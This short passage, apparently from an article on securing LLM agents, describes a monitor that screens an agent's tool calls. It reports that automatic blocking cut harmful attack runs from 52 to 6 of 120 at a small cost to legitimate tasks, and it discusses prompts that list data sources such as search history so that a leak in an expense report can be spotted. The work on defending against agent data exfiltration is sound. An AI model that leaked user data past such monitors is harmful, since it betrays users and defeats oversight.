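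The monitor can also block calls without asking anyone. With a small Llama model as the agent, blocking reduced harmful attack runs from 52 to 6 out of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the program handle the clear cases and asking a person only when evidence is missing. People would then get fewer prompts, and a larger share of them would need human judgement.

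A prompt of this kind could even help with the expense report. If it listed the user's search history among the sources, the user might wonder why an expense report needed it and look for the sentence about non-compete agreements. But the monitor must treat a document as if it may contain something from every source the agent read while writing it, so the prompt would list the search history even if the agent had left it out of the report.
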